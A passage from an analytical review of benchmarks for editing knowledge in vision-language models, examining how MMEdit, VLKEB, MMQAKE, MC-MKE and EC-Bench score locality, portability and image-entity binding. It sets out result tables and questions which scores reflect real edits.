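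How often this happens depends on how close the retrieved questions are to the edited ones. VLKEB's questions mostly ask what city, person or building a picture shows, so the nearest question to one about a city may well be a paraphrase of the edited one. MEND's scores look consistent with this. On MMEdit's questions, it reaches 99.5 to 99.8 per cent for text generality and gives the edit's target answer to about 98 per cent of similar questions about the edited picture. Han and colleagues attribute the low scores on such questions to the difficulty of telling visually similar things apart, but these questions use the edited picture, not a similar one.

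The issue changes which version of their method looks best. One variant uses only the two penalties for the edited question with an unrelated picture and with none. On MMEdit's questions, it compares with the full loss as follows, again with BLIP2-OPT first:

| Input | Two penalties | Full loss |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question, unrelated picture | 98.0 / 90.0 | 48.5 / 62.0 |
| Edited question, no picture | 100 / 96.0 | 37.5 / 76.0 |
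| Similar question, no picture | 100 / 97.0 | 60.0 / 88.0 |
| Edited question, similar picture | 45.5 / 38.5 | 25.0 / 52.0 |
| Similar question, edited picture | 3.0 / 2.0 | 36.5 / 64.5 |

Han and colleagues prefer the full loss because they find the simpler variant unstable. Yet a model that gives the target for the edited picture, but not when the picture is missing or unrelated, does most of what an edit requires. Interpreting the scores of 3.0 and 2.0 would require reading the similar questions. If they are paraphrases, the scores are successes, and the simpler variant is probably the better editor on this dataset. If they ask about something else, such as the colour of the boy's shirt, the scores show a serious fault.

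Whether an input is in scope therefore cannot be determined from similar wording alone. The edited question with a new picture tests generality if the picture shows Wichita Falls, and locality if it shows Denton. After VLKEB edits with MEND, BLIP2-OPT gives the target answer for 98.2 per cent of second photographs of the same place or thing, but also for 58 per cent of pictures from similar questions and 87 per cent of unrelated pictures, which should be the easiest to tell apart from the edited one.

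The boundary is less clear for MMEdit's edits because their answers are often common words. If the edit target for "Is there a tree in front of the building?" is "yes", an unrelated picture might also show a tree in front of a building, making "yes" correct. A perfect editor would then score below 100. Han and colleagues do not report the unedited baseline, which would indicate how far below.

Without its picture, the edited question has no right answer, because nobody can tell what colour "this boy's" shoes are. The fairest standard in that case is the usual one, that the model should respond as it did before the edit. The dataset supplies an answer for the similar question with its own picture, so a tester could check directly whether the model still gets it right.

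### Reference answers and probability shifts

Locality scoring has related problems in text-only models, where the criterion is usually called specificity. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine tests that compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset instead of with its answer before the edit. They see three problems: the model may never have known the reference answer; it may know the answer but phrase it differently, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology"; and when teacher forcing supplies "Massachusetts", it can predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

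When unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 locality questions from the ZsRE dataset, only 33 per cent of its answers agreed with the reference, as judged by another language model. Of the answers that agreed, 0.5 per cent matched the reference word for word. Teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6 per cent on the questions the model could answer and 37.6 per cent on those it could not, so this score hardly depends on whether the model can answer correctly.

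Liu and colleagues then varied the strength of a penalty meant to protect other knowledge in the editing method MEMIT. As they weakened it ten-thousandfold, token accuracy on ZsRE stayed between 39.4 and 43.4 per cent. The unedited model scored 38.5 per cent, so by this measure every edit improved locality.

Their alternative compares the model's probabilities for the first token after the question, before and after the edit. One version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and another counts how many of the $k$ most probable tokens remain in the top $k$:

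$$\frac{|S_k(\theta) \cap S_k(\theta')|}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$, this overlap fell from 82.6 to 29.4 per cent as the penalty weakened. It also ranked ten editing methods in almost the same order on two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two reference-based scores had correlations of only 0.28 and −0.09.

The objection about unknown reference answers does not apply to MMEdit and VLKEB, whose formulas already compare the model's outputs before and after the edit. Teacher forcing could still inflate their scores if the comparison includes the later tokens of a supplied answer. Liu and colleagues object to tests that check only whether the model prefers the old answer to the edit target, because they miss large changes that do not favour that target. De-VQA's rule misses these changes too.

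Their own measure does not directly test damage either. The penalty they vary limits changes inside the network, so a measure of changed output would be expected to vary with it, whether or not any knowledge was lost. The comparison also covers only one token, so with $k = 1$ a model that used to answer "Denton" and now begins "The city is Denton" would lose a mark, although it still recognises Denton.

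## Portability: whether the model can use the new knowledge

Locality is about answers that should stay the same after an edit. Portability is about answers that should change even though nobody edited them directly. If a model now takes the person in a photograph to be the actor Andre Braugher, it should also give Braugher's birthplace when someone asks where that person was born. Huang and colleagues define the score as

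$$\text{portability} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(i_e, x_p; \theta') = y_p\}\big],$$

where $x_p$ is a new question about the edited photograph and $y_p$ is its answer. In the generality tests the right answer is always the edit target, but here it is something else. A model that has merely learned to say "Andre Braugher" whenever it receives this photograph passes the test of text generality and fails this one.

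### From one hop to four

VLKEB's one-hop question about Braugher's photograph is "What city is the birth place of the person in the picture?" To answer it properly, the model must combine the edited fact that the picture shows Braugher with the fact, learned in its original training, that he was born in Chicago. In longer questions, the model must also find each intermediate answer itself. For example, the three-hop question, about the time zone of the city where he studied, doesn't name the Juilliard School or New York.

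The four-hop question, which leads from his home in Chicago to the time zone of the country's largest city, is a weak test of the edit because the answer is the same for anyone who lives in the United States. If the actor really shown in the photograph also lived in the United States, the right answer is "Eastern Time Zone" both before and after the edit, and a model that ignored the edit could still get it right.

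### One-hop scores and the unedited baseline

Huang and colleagues report these portability scores for one-hop questions. The first row, taken from their appendix, gives each model's score before any edit.

| Method | BLIP2-OPT | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.72 | 38.36 | 40.38 | 34.32 | 44.25 |
| Fine-tuning, language side | 17.13 | 27.13 | 30.23 | 16.15 | 42.77 |
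| Fine-tuning, vision side | 27.22 | 37.06 | 54.43 | 30.61 | 74.09 |
| KE | 34.73 | 48.06 | 48.62 | 42.10 | 46.82 |
| IKE | 44.22 | 54.30 | 63.33 | 57.99 | 64.83 |
| SERAC | 15.25 | 49.22 | 45.03 | 38.22 | 48.52 |
| MEND | 28.80 | 40.09 | 40.39 | 32.35 | 37.68 |

IKE is best on every model except mPLUG-Owl2. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its prompt, which supplies the new fact and worked examples. When the prompt includes the name "Andre Braugher", the model can answer the question almost as if it named him. SERAC also supplies the stored edit, but without IKE's many examples. Its very low score on BLIP2-OPT is probably due instead to its counterfactual model there, the tiny OPT-125M, which is unlikely to have learned many birthplaces.

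The methods that change weights mostly score far below IKE. Huang and colleagues say this is because these methods fit the single edited case and ignore the facts connected to it.

The results look worse when compared with those of the unedited models. On LLaVA-1.5, MEND has a reliability of 99.54, but its portability score is 40.39, almost the same as the unedited model's 40.38. Averaged over the five models, MEND scores 35.9, slightly below the unedited average of 36.8. Ten of the thirty scores are lower than the unedited model's. Language-side fine-tuning lowers the score on all five models, and on Qwen-VL the score falls from 34.32 to 16.15. KE looks better in this comparison than in the raw scores, because it improves on every unedited model by 3 to 10 points.

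The natural summary is the net gain, the score after the edit minus the score before. If whole answers count, the net gain is $a - b$, where $a$ is the share of questions the edit corrects and $b$ is the share it spoils. On Qwen-VL the net gains are:

- IKE: 57.99 − 34.32 = +23.67
- KE: 42.10 − 34.32 = +7.78
- SERAC: 38.22 − 34.32 = +3.90
- MEND: 32.35 − 34.32 = −1.97
- Fine-tuning, vision side: 30.61 − 34.32 = −3.71
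- Fine-tuning, language side: 16.15 − 34.32 = −18.17

The smallest of these differences mean little, because some scores for the other models differ by up to 2.4 unexplained points between the paper's main table and its appendix, though the Qwen-VL scores agree. A net gain near zero is also ambiguous, because Huang and colleagues do not report $a$ and $b$ separately. MEND may have left nearly all the answers unchanged, or corrected about as many as it spoiled.

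Language-side fine-tuning probably causes the large loss because the last layer has learned to produce "Andre Braugher" too readily. The model would then give his name even when the question asks for a city, and lose marks it had before the edit. MEND cannot be doing this often on VLKEB's portability questions, or its scores would also have fallen well below the baseline.

The effect of vision-side fine-tuning is hard to predict. It gains about 30 points on mPLUG-Owl2 and 14 on LLaVA-1.5, but on the other three models it gains almost nothing or loses points. In principle it is a promising way to make an edit portable, because if the edited vision side sends the language model the vectors it would normally receive for a picture of Braugher, the unchanged language model can recall his birthplace as usual. This may be what happens on mPLUG-Owl2. On other models, the training may produce vectors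 that prompt the language model to give his name but don't represent him as a person. The location of the edit doesn't by itself explain the difference, because fine-tuning changes a layer of the vision encoder in both Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2.

*Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (2026) still uses VLKEB's portability questions to evaluate a new method on the same models, BLIP2-OPT and LLaVA-1.5, which score 27 and 40 points respectively before any edit.

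### How an unedited model can score

Before the edit, the model has no basis for linking the photograph to Braugher, yet it scores between 27 and 44 per cent on questions about him. This can happen in at least three ways.

The first is partial credit. If VLKEB uses teacher-forced token accuracy, as its reliability scores suggest, a wrong answer can receive most of the credit. A model that predicts "Central" when the target is "Eastern Time Zone" will still get "Time" and "Zone" right.

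A model can also guess correctly, because VLKEB's relations include country, currency, language, nationality and time zone, each of which has a few very common answers. For example, "English" will often be the right answer when the question asks for the official language of the country where an unnamed actor lives.

Third, the old and new entities may share the fact being tested. VLKEB matches entities only by the kinds of relation they have, but entities matched this way often share the values of those relations too. For example, Wichita Falls and Fort Smith are both in the United States and on Central Time, so questions about the country or time zone cannot reveal whether the edit worked, though a question about the state can because the cities are in different states.

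Some portability questions have the same answer before and after the edit. *Hybrid-DMKG* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which extended VLKEB's portability test, includes an example in the prompt used to generate questions. The edit changes a picture of Bremerton, Washington, to Long Branch, New Jersey. The question asks for the country, and the answer is "United States", so a model that still recognises Bremerton passes. Huang and colleagues do not report how many of their questions have this fault, so it is unknown how much of the baseline comes from them. Removing these questions would be better than subtracting a baseline, because they cannot distinguish a successful edit from a failed one.

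### Whether the model knows the other facts

A model can also fail a portability question because it lacks a fact that the edit was not meant to supply. If it has not learned where Braugher was born, it will not answer "Chicago", even if the edit makes it identify him correctly in the photograph. VLKEB's one-hop scores do not separate a missing fact from a failure to use the edit.

Nikandrou and colleagues took a step towards separating them. For each cultural concept in their benchmark, they wrote questions from its Wikipedia page and asked them in two forms, one that names the concept and one that shows its picture. For example, "In which region is the nadaswaram commonly played at weddings?" becomes "In which region is this wind instrument commonly played at weddings?" They also discarded questions that GPT-5.2 could answer correctly without the image, which removes many guessable questions.

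Before any edit, every model tested scored higher when the question named the concept than when it showed a picture of it. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters scored 39.3 with the name and 24.3 with the picture, and GPT-5.2 scored 67.7 and 40.2. The score with the name roughly estimates how well the model could do if it recognised every picture. So if this Qwen3-VL model scored 39 on the picture questions after an edit, it would be using nearly all its knowledge of the concepts, even though 39 looks like a poor result.

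Nikandrou and colleagues ask the picture questions after an edit to measure what they call image portability, and they conclude that it is low. They also measure text portability by asking about the concept's appearance without showing a picture, such as what a nadaswaram's body is made of. This is a stranger thing to expect of an edit than image portability, because the edit only trains the model to give a name. It doesn't require the model to connect that name with wood or a flaring bell, whereas a person who learned what a nadaswaram looks like from a photograph could describe one afterwards.

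### Longer chains

Huang and colleagues report that portability declines as the number of hops rises, for nearly all models and methods. They measure it as the percentage change from the unedited model's score on the same questions. These are their results for Qwen-VL, with the net gain in brackets:

| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.32 | 35.06 | 36.29 | 42.50 |
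| Fine-tuning, language side | 16.15 (−18.17) | 12.09 (−22.97) | 9.90 (−26.39) | 10.14 (−32.36) |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 30.61 (−3.71) | 31.74 (−3.32) | 32.23 (−4.06) | 36.82 (−5.68) |
| KE | 42.10 (+7.78) | 42.34 (+7.28) | 42.16 (+5.87) | 47.72 (+5.22) |
| IKE | 57.99 (+23.67) | 55.15 (+20.09) | 53.29 (+17.00) | 56.23 (+13.73) |
| SERAC | 38.22 (+3.90) | 40.16 (+5.10) | 38.58 (+2.29) | 42.41 (−0.09) |
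| MEND | 32.35 (−1.97) | 34.91 (−0.15) | 35.98 (−0.31) | 42.19 (−0.31) |

The unedited model does better on four-hop questions than on one-hop questions, and so do BLIP2-OPT and MiniGPT-4. This is probably because longer chains of facts tend to end in a time zone, a language or a large country, which a model can guess. KE's score rises by more than five points from one hop to four while its net gain shrinks, so the raw scores alone would be misleading.

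Across all five models, the decline is less general than Huang and colleagues say. From one hop to four, the percentage change from the baseline gets worse in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and method and better in the other 12. The decline is clearest for IKE, whose net gain falls on every model, by 5 to 11 points. The other methods had much smaller gains at one hop. IKE's decline makes sense because its prompt supplies only the person's identity, so each extra hop adds a fact that the model has to know already.

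Even IKE's four-hop scores are too high to come from following the chain alone. If Qwen-VL knew each fact with a probability of 0.58, roughly its one-hop score, and the facts were independent, it would know all four in about 11% of cases ($0.58^4 \approx 0.11$), but its four-hop score is 56.23. The 11% estimate is too low because some later facts, such as the country Chicago is in, are easier than a birthplace, but much of the score probably comes from guesses and partial credit.

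*MedMKEB* (2025), a benchmark for medical models, also shows that performance generally declines from one hop to three. LLaVA-Med gained the most from edits at one hop, but at three hops it did worse than before the edit. IKE was again among the most stable methods.

### Editing the linking fact as well

To see whether portability could be improved, Huang and colleagues made two edits before each test. The first told the model that the photograph shows Andre Braugher. The second, a text question, taught it the fact that links him to the answer: "In which city was Andre Braugher born?", with the target "Chicago". Then they asked the usual one-hop question about the birthplace of the person in the picture. The table gives the scores after the first edit alone and after both:

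| Method | BLIP2-OPT | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | 17.13 → 46.71 | 27.13 → 44.65 | 30.23 → 74.79 | 16.15 → 88.88 | 42.77 → 59.37 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 27.22 → 39.00 | 37.06 → 56.91 | 54.43 → 84.81 | 30.61 → 55.15 | 74.09 → 93.80 |
| SERAC | 16.16 → 32.12 | 47.49 → 51.10 | 45.03 → 72.75 | 38.22 → 54.44 | 48.52 → 67.91 |
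| MEND | 28.75 → 68.18 | 39.19 → 53.83 | 40.39 → 70.73 | 32.35 → 69.41 | 37.68 → 70.71 |

Every score rises, but not necessarily because the edited models can use the new identity once they have the linking fact. Huang and colleagues looked at what SERAC retrieved and found that the question about the birthplace of the person in the picture is often closer in wording to the stored question about Braugher's birthplace than to the stored question about who the actor is. SERAC then retrieves the birthplace edit, which contains the answer, and doesn't use the identity edit. Huang and colleagues call this a "cheat sheet".

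They conclude that with fine-tuning and MEND, the weights had absorbed the linking fact, and suggest that training the editing methods directly on portability might help. However, fine-tuning and MEND may be taking much the same shortcut as SERAC. A model that has just learned to answer "Chicago" to one question about a birthplace may give that answer to other questions about birthplaces, whoever is in the picture.

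This would explain the most striking result in the table, Qwen-VL's rise from 16.15 to 88.88. The last answer trained into its language layers is "Andre Braugher" after the first edit, which is wrong for a question about a city, and "Chicago" after the second, which is right. A model that tends to repeat its latest target would therefore go from a very low score to a very high one. The smaller rises on BLIP2-OPT and MiniGPT-4 show that this tendency can't fully explain every model's results.

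Two controls would help settle the question. A tester could ask for the birthplace of a different actor in a different photograph. If the model still said "Chicago", its answer would not depend on who was in the picture. The tester could also ask the unedited model the text question about Braugher, to see how often it lacked the linking fact before the edit. Huang and colleagues already had the questions for this, but they report neither control.

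*MemEIC* (Seong, Park and colleagues, 2025) turned the two-edit test into a benchmark called CCKEB. It extends VLKEB by pairing each edit to what a picture shows with an edit to a fact about the newly assigned entity. In the paper's example, one edit corrects the identity of the person in a photo from Boris Johnson to Donald Trump, and the other updates Trump's position from 45th to 47th president. The test question asks what position the person in the photo recently assumed, and the score is the share of such questions that the model answers with the updated fact.

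Because the fact has changed, an unedited model should rarely know the answer, so the baseline should be less of a problem than in VLKEB. The shortcut is still possible, since the answer is again the target of the second edit. Seong and colleagues' own editing method makes it less likely because the second lookup depends on the first. The method splits the question in two, looks up the person by comparing both the picture and the wording with stored edits, and puts the person's name into the second question before looking up the position.

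### MMQAKE: checking the intermediate answers

All the tests so far score only the final answer. Yuan and colleagues built MMQAKE to check the steps in between as well. It uses 1,278 of VLKEB's edits and the same 4,819 chains of facts. Yuan and colleagues count identifying the picture as a hop, so their two to five hops correspond to one to four in VLKEB.

In their example, the edit relabels a photograph of the musician Roy Bittan as Gustavo Santaolalla. The question asks for the capital of the country where the person was born, so the right answer changes from Washington, D.C., to Buenos Aires. This is a much better item than the one about Bremerton because the old and new answers differ and a model can't get it right by guessing the most common country.

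Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT write three rewordings of every question and split each chain into sub-questions, 11,773 in all. They also repeat the test with VLKEB's second photograph of the same person or place. There are two scores:

- Multihop accuracy counts a question as right if the final answer is right.
- Hop-wise accuracy counts it as right only if the model also answers every sub-question correctly.

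Both require an exact match with the reference answer or one of its aliases from Wikidata, such as "Buenos Ayres" for Buenos Aires. Each answer has 9.5 aliases on average. These are the results with the original photographs, with multihop accuracy before the slash and hop-wise accuracy after it:

| Method | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Q-Former | 3.73 / 0.20 | 4.63 / 0.44 | 4.69 / 0.44 |
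| Fine-tuning, all weights | 0.32 / 0.02 | 1.66 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.00 |
| MEND | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
| SERAC | 5.75 / 0.00 | 6.58 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.00 |
| IKE | 16.64 / 6.16 | 38.93 / 16.38 | 15.48 / 6.14 |
| Hybrid-DMKG | 47.55 / 28.88 | 53.75 / 29.90 | 35.86 / 24.73 |

(LLaVA-1.5 has no Q-Former, so the first row presumably refers to its projector.)

On LLaVA-1.5, MEND scores 40.39 on VLKEB's one-hop questions but only 0.23 on the corresponding questions in MMQAKE, and IKE falls from 63.33 to 37.48. Although the questions are worded differently, the edits and facts are the same, so much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. This fits the suspicion that VLKEB's portability scores consist largely of partial credit.

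But exact match can also be too harsh. A model that replies "He was born in Chicago" when the reference is "Chicago" is right but scores zero. The matching rule can also change scores a lot. When Yuan and colleagues removed the aliases, the multihop accuracy of their own method on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 53.75 to 23.01 per cent, although the model's answers were no worse. They also give no scores for the unedited models, so MEND's near-zero results may mean that the edit damaged the models, or that these models rarely reply in the required form.

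The second photograph lowers most of the scores by varying amounts. IKE's multihop accuracy drops only from 38.93 to 37.61 on LLaVA-1.5, but from 15.48 to 9.86 on MiniGPT-4.

Hop-wise accuracy adds most for the longer chains. The following results are for LLaVA-1.5 with the original photographs, and the hops follow VLKEB's count:

| Method and score | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
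|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE, final answer right | 37.48 | 38.53 | 42.41 | 37.30 |
| IKE, every step right | 37.01 | 15.27 | 8.55 | 2.25 |
| Hybrid-DMKG, final answer right | 57.27 | 52.26 | 52.25 | 52.61 |
| Hybrid-DMKG, every step right | 53.44 | 35.54 | 18.02 | 9.28 |

With IKE, the final answer is right about as often after four hops as after one, but the share of chains with every step right falls from 37 per cent to about 2 per cent. At four hops, about 94 per cent of the correct final answers come with at least one wrong step. Yuan and colleagues suggest that several paths can lead to the same answer, and acknowledge that a score based on the final answer may hide faulty reasoning. Since MMQAKE gives no partial credit, the remaining explanations are guessing, shared facts and chains that converge, as when chains starting from different American homes all end at Eastern Time.

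However, a wrong step does not prove that the model guessed. The model answers each sub-question separately, and it may fail one because of wording or format even though it had the fact when it answered the full question. Exact match can also reject a good answer at any step, so hop-wise accuracy would fall as the number of hops grows even if the model's knowledge were equally good throughout.

Hybrid-DMKG, Yuan and colleagues' own method, leads by a wide margin, but it has an advantage over the other methods because it can look up facts that IKE's model, for example, has to recall. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores facts in an external knowledge graph. Another language model splits the question into steps, CLIP matches the picture to an entity in the graph, and the method looks up that entity's facts for each later step. The graph starts from MMKG, which is also where Huang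 and colleagues got the facts behind the questions.

Its remaining errors begin at the first step, where CLIP finds the right entity in 63.87 per cent of cases with the original photographs and 55.01 per cent with the second photographs. IKE has the opposite problem because its prompt always contains the new name but none of the facts about the person or place.

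## Whether an edit changes what the model recognises

A model that gives the wrong birthplace after the Andre Braugher edit may recognise Braugher in the photograph but not recall where he was born, or it may still recognise the actor who is really there and have learned only to say "Andre Braugher" when asked who he is. VLKEB's portability scores can't distinguish these failures. To do so, a test has to treat the image-entity binding (this photograph shows Braugher) and the entity-entity relation (Braugher was born in Chicago) as separate pieces of knowledge and check which one the edit changed.

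### Three ways to edit one answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, built a benchmark around this distinction. Their example is a model that names the wrong club for a footballer in a photograph. It may have mistaken Alexis Mac Allister for Lionel Messi, or it may have recognised Messi correctly and have his club wrong. They write the knowledge behind such an answer as

$$(i, e) \times_{e = s} (s, r, o) = (i, r, o),$$

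where $i$ is the image, $e$ the entity it shows, and $(s, r, o)$ a fact with a subject, a relation and an object. The right-hand side is the answer a user gets, with no name in between. MC-MKE has a type of edit for each of the three expressions, and Zhang and colleagues illustrate all three with the cover of H. G. Wells's *The Invisible Man*:

- An edit to what the image shows makes the model call the book *The Pilgrim's Progress*.
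- An edit to a textual fact makes it give Sanskrit as the language of *Invisible Man*, with only a black image as visual input.
- An edit to a fact asked through the image makes it give Sanskrit as the language of "the book in the picture".

A model could satisfy the last of these by mistaking the book for another that really is in Sanskrit. The dataset therefore adds a sentence saying that the book's language has changed, so that the edit has only one sensible reading.

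Consistency, the benchmark's new criterion, requires an edit to one kind of knowledge to carry over to the others. After the edit that makes the model recognise the pictured book as *The Pilgrim's Progress*, it should say that the book's language is English. After the textual edit, it should answer "Sanskrit" when shown the cover, and after the edit made using the cover, it should answer "Sanskrit" when asked in text.

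The printed examples have flaws. Wells also wrote in English, so the question about *The Pilgrim's Progress* has the same answer before and after the edit. *Invisible Man*, without "The", is a different novel, by Ralph Ellison, so the textual fact and the cover may not belong to the same book.

Data selection is otherwise stricter than in VLKEB. Zhang and colleagues kept only facts that the models could recall in text, pictures they could identify, and combined questions they answered correctly. For an edit to what the image shows, the models also had to recall the relevant fact about the new entity, so a consistency failure can't be due simply to the model lacking that fact. The test set has 920 edits to what the image shows and 982 of each other type.

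The scores below count whole answers, with an average of about 18 accepted aliases each. Reliability comes before the slash and consistency after it.

| Model and method | What the image shows | Textual fact | Fact asked through the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, fine-tuning, vision side | 89.57 / 38.07 | 91.75 / 87.57 | 84.83 / 76.37 |
| InstructBLIP, fine-tuning, language side | 98.48 / 9.09 | 99.49 / 90.43 | 91.65 / 86.46 |
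| InstructBLIP, MEND, language side | 88.58 / 9.46 | 66.49 / 55.90 | 70.57 / 50.50 |
| InstructBLIP, IKE | 68.26 / 49.05 | 81.06 / 73.73 | 71.59 / 48.17 |
| MiniGPT-v2, fine-tuning, vision side | 98.04 / 16.67 | 98.78 / 31.67 | 98.98 / 24.13 |
| MiniGPT-v2, fine-tuning, language side | 95.76 / 8.71 | 97.35 / 91.24 | 88.49 / 84.32 |
| MiniGPT-v2, MEND, language side | 26.52 / 4.54 | 2.85 / 3.25 | 34.21 / 6.72 |
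| MiniGPT-v2, IKE | 47.61 / 60.60 | 30.55 / 21.18 | 62.73 / 21.49 |

SERAC's scores equal those of language-side fine-tuning throughout, because Zhang and colleagues used the fine-tuned model as its counterfactual model.

Language-side fine-tuning scores very well on the two kinds of factual edit and very poorly on edits to what the image shows. The factual edits are an easier test because the answer to the consistency question is the edit target, so a model that answers every question with the target, such as "Sanskrit", passes. Fine-tuned InstructBLIP came close to doing this, getting only 3.95 per cent of unrelated questions right after a textual edit. Zhang and colleagues warn of this problem. After an edit to what the image shows, the consistency question usually needs an answer other than the target, and language-side fine-tuning gives the right answer about 9 per cent of the time.

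Even some of that 9 per cent may not be due to the edit. When Zhang and colleagues applied MEND to the vision side of MiniGPT-v2, only 7.57 per cent of the edits to what the image shows succeeded, yet consistency was 11.36 per cent. Some questions must have had the same answer before and after the edit, as with the two English books.

MC-MKE thus shows that edited models seldom use the new identity. It has no question about the old one.

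### What happens to the old identity

EC-Bench, which Wu and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a test of whether an edit changes what the model recognises. In their running example, an edit relabels a picture of Joe Biden as Donald Trump. The tester then asks in text alone, "What is the full name of Biden?" The answer should not change, because the edit concerned a picture, but many edited models reply "Donald Trump". Wu and colleagues call this entity identity confusion.

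The benchmark takes 1,545 edits from VLKEB's test set. For an edit that rebinds image $i$ from entity $e$ to entity $e^*$, it has three probes:

- Identity confusion is the rate at which the model gives $e^*$ in reply to a text-only question about $e$. DeepSeek-Chat, a language model, wrote these questions by putting the old name into the edited question, so "Who is the actor featured in this image?" becomes "Who is the actor Jack Webb?"
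- Persistence of the old binding is the rate at which the model, given the picture, chooses a fact about $e$ over one about $e^*$. When an edit relabels Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten, the question asks for the man's best-known role and offers Joe Friday (Webb's) as option A and Holly Martins (Cotten's) as option B.
- Generalization of the new binding is success on open questions about the picture whose answers are facts about $e^*$. These come from VLKEB's portability questions.

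A good edit should score low on confusion and persistence and high on generalization. Testing for the old binding requires an indirect question because a model could recognise Webb and still reply "Joseph Cotten" when asked for a name.

Wu and colleagues score all three by token accuracy with teacher forcing. Unedited models therefore get some credit for confusion. One edit turns County Tipperary into County Waterford, for example, and a model that begins its answer with "County" has part of the target right. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

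| Method | Reliability | Identity confusion | Old binding | New binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, language side | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| KE | 99.2 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 38.1 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |

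MEND succeeds 99.0 per cent of the time by the usual measure, but the score for the old binding does not change after the edit and the score for the new one falls slightly. Confusion rises from 26.1 to 97.2. On the other three models, confusion starts between 25 and 32 and rises to 94.2 (MiniGPT-4), 68.8 (Qwen-VL) and 78.4 (mPLUG-Owl2) after editing with MEND.

Vision-side fine-tuning adds no confusion on any model because it has no effect on questions without a picture, so its scores for the two bindings are more informative. On LLaVA the old binding falls to 51.2, about what guessing between two options would give, while a complete rebinding would bring it near zero. On mPLUG-Owl2 the old binding falls from 84.7 to 29.4 and the new one rises from 43.8 to 52.3, so the edit does seem to change what the model recognises in many cases. On Qwen-VL the old binding falls from 72.6 to 35.0, but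 the new one barely rises and only 4.0 per cent of answers about other pictures stay the same, which looks more like damage to the model's vision than a new identity.

IKE, which supplies the new name in its prompt, scores highest on the new binding for three of the four models and comes within 0.1 points of SERAC on MiniGPT-4, but it still causes a good deal of confusion.

### Does the model still recognise the old person?

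Wu and colleagues infer that the edited model still recognises Biden in the picture but has learned a false relation from the name "Biden" to the name "Trump". This would explain why it answers "Trump" when asked who is pictured, why it also calls Biden "Trump" in text, and why it still answers other questions about the picture with facts about Biden.

Good evidence supports the claim that the model still recognises the old person after a MEND edit. On LLaVA, the average probability of the old answer hardly changes (88.1 before the edit and 88.0 after). MEND also changes only the last three of the language model's 32 layers, so it can't alter any recognition that happens in the earlier ones.

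*Hopping Too Late* (2024) suggests that a name that first appears in the last three layers would leave the model almost no layers in which to look up a further fact, such as a birthplace. In text-only models answering two-step questions, the lower layers work out the intermediate entity and the upper layers then use it to find the answer. When the intermediate entity appeared too late, feeding the later vectors back into earlier layers often produced the right answer.

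The old-binding probe always lists the old answer as option A, so a model that tends to choose A gets a high score whatever it recognises. Some options are also wrong. For the picture of County Tipperary relabelled as County Waterford, the question asks for the province and offers Munster for the old county and Leinster for the new one, but Waterford is also in Munster. A perfectly edited model that knows this would choose A and count as retaining the old binding. However, these faults apply equally before and after an edit, and the low scores of IKE and vision-side fine-tuning show that LLaVA doesn't always choose A.

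A low score on the old binding does not prove that the binding has moved, either. KE lowers MiniGPT-4's score on the old binding from 73.0 to 25.7, but the score on the new binding also falls slightly, from 38.1 to 37.0. The edited model may instead have begun its replies with something other than a letter.

As further evidence, Wu and colleagues note that scores for the new binding are mostly lower than those for the old one. This is weak evidence, because one test offers two options and the other requires an open answer, sometimes after several steps. The unedited model also has the same gap.

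An edited model may also score low on the new binding because it has trouble combining facts it knows or recalling them from a picture. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large language models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, without letting them reason in writing first. They answered only 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions correctly from memory, although they knew every fact involved. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared 14 vision-language models with the language models inside them and found that 11 recalled facts less well from a picture than their language models did from text. In the badly affected models that it examined, the entity in the picture was identified too late for the layers that normally recall facts to use it. A model could therefore have the new binding and still miss many of these questions. That would explain scores well below 100, but not why MEND's score is no higher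 than the unedited model's while vision-side fine-tuning gains 14 points on the same questions.

### A false link, or a habit tied to the question?

The evidence for a false relation between the two names is weaker. The confusion question is nearly a copy of the edited question, with a name in place of the reference to the image. A model that had learned to answer "Joseph Cotten" to anything beginning "Who is the actor" would show maximum confusion without linking Cotten to Webb in particular. EC-Bench doesn't include a simple control for this, which would be to ask the same model "Who is the actor Lily Tomlin?" If it still replied "Joseph Cotten", the cause would be the wording of the question.

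The results for IKE and SERAC make the wording explanation more likely. The edit that IKE puts in the prompt and SERAC stores in memory doesn't include the old name, so neither method supplies a relation between Webb and Cotten. With IKE, the model can copy the answer to a similar question, and SERAC's classifier can mistake the text question for the edited one. Wu and colleagues instead see confusion across such different methods as a sign that it is inherent in this kind of editing.

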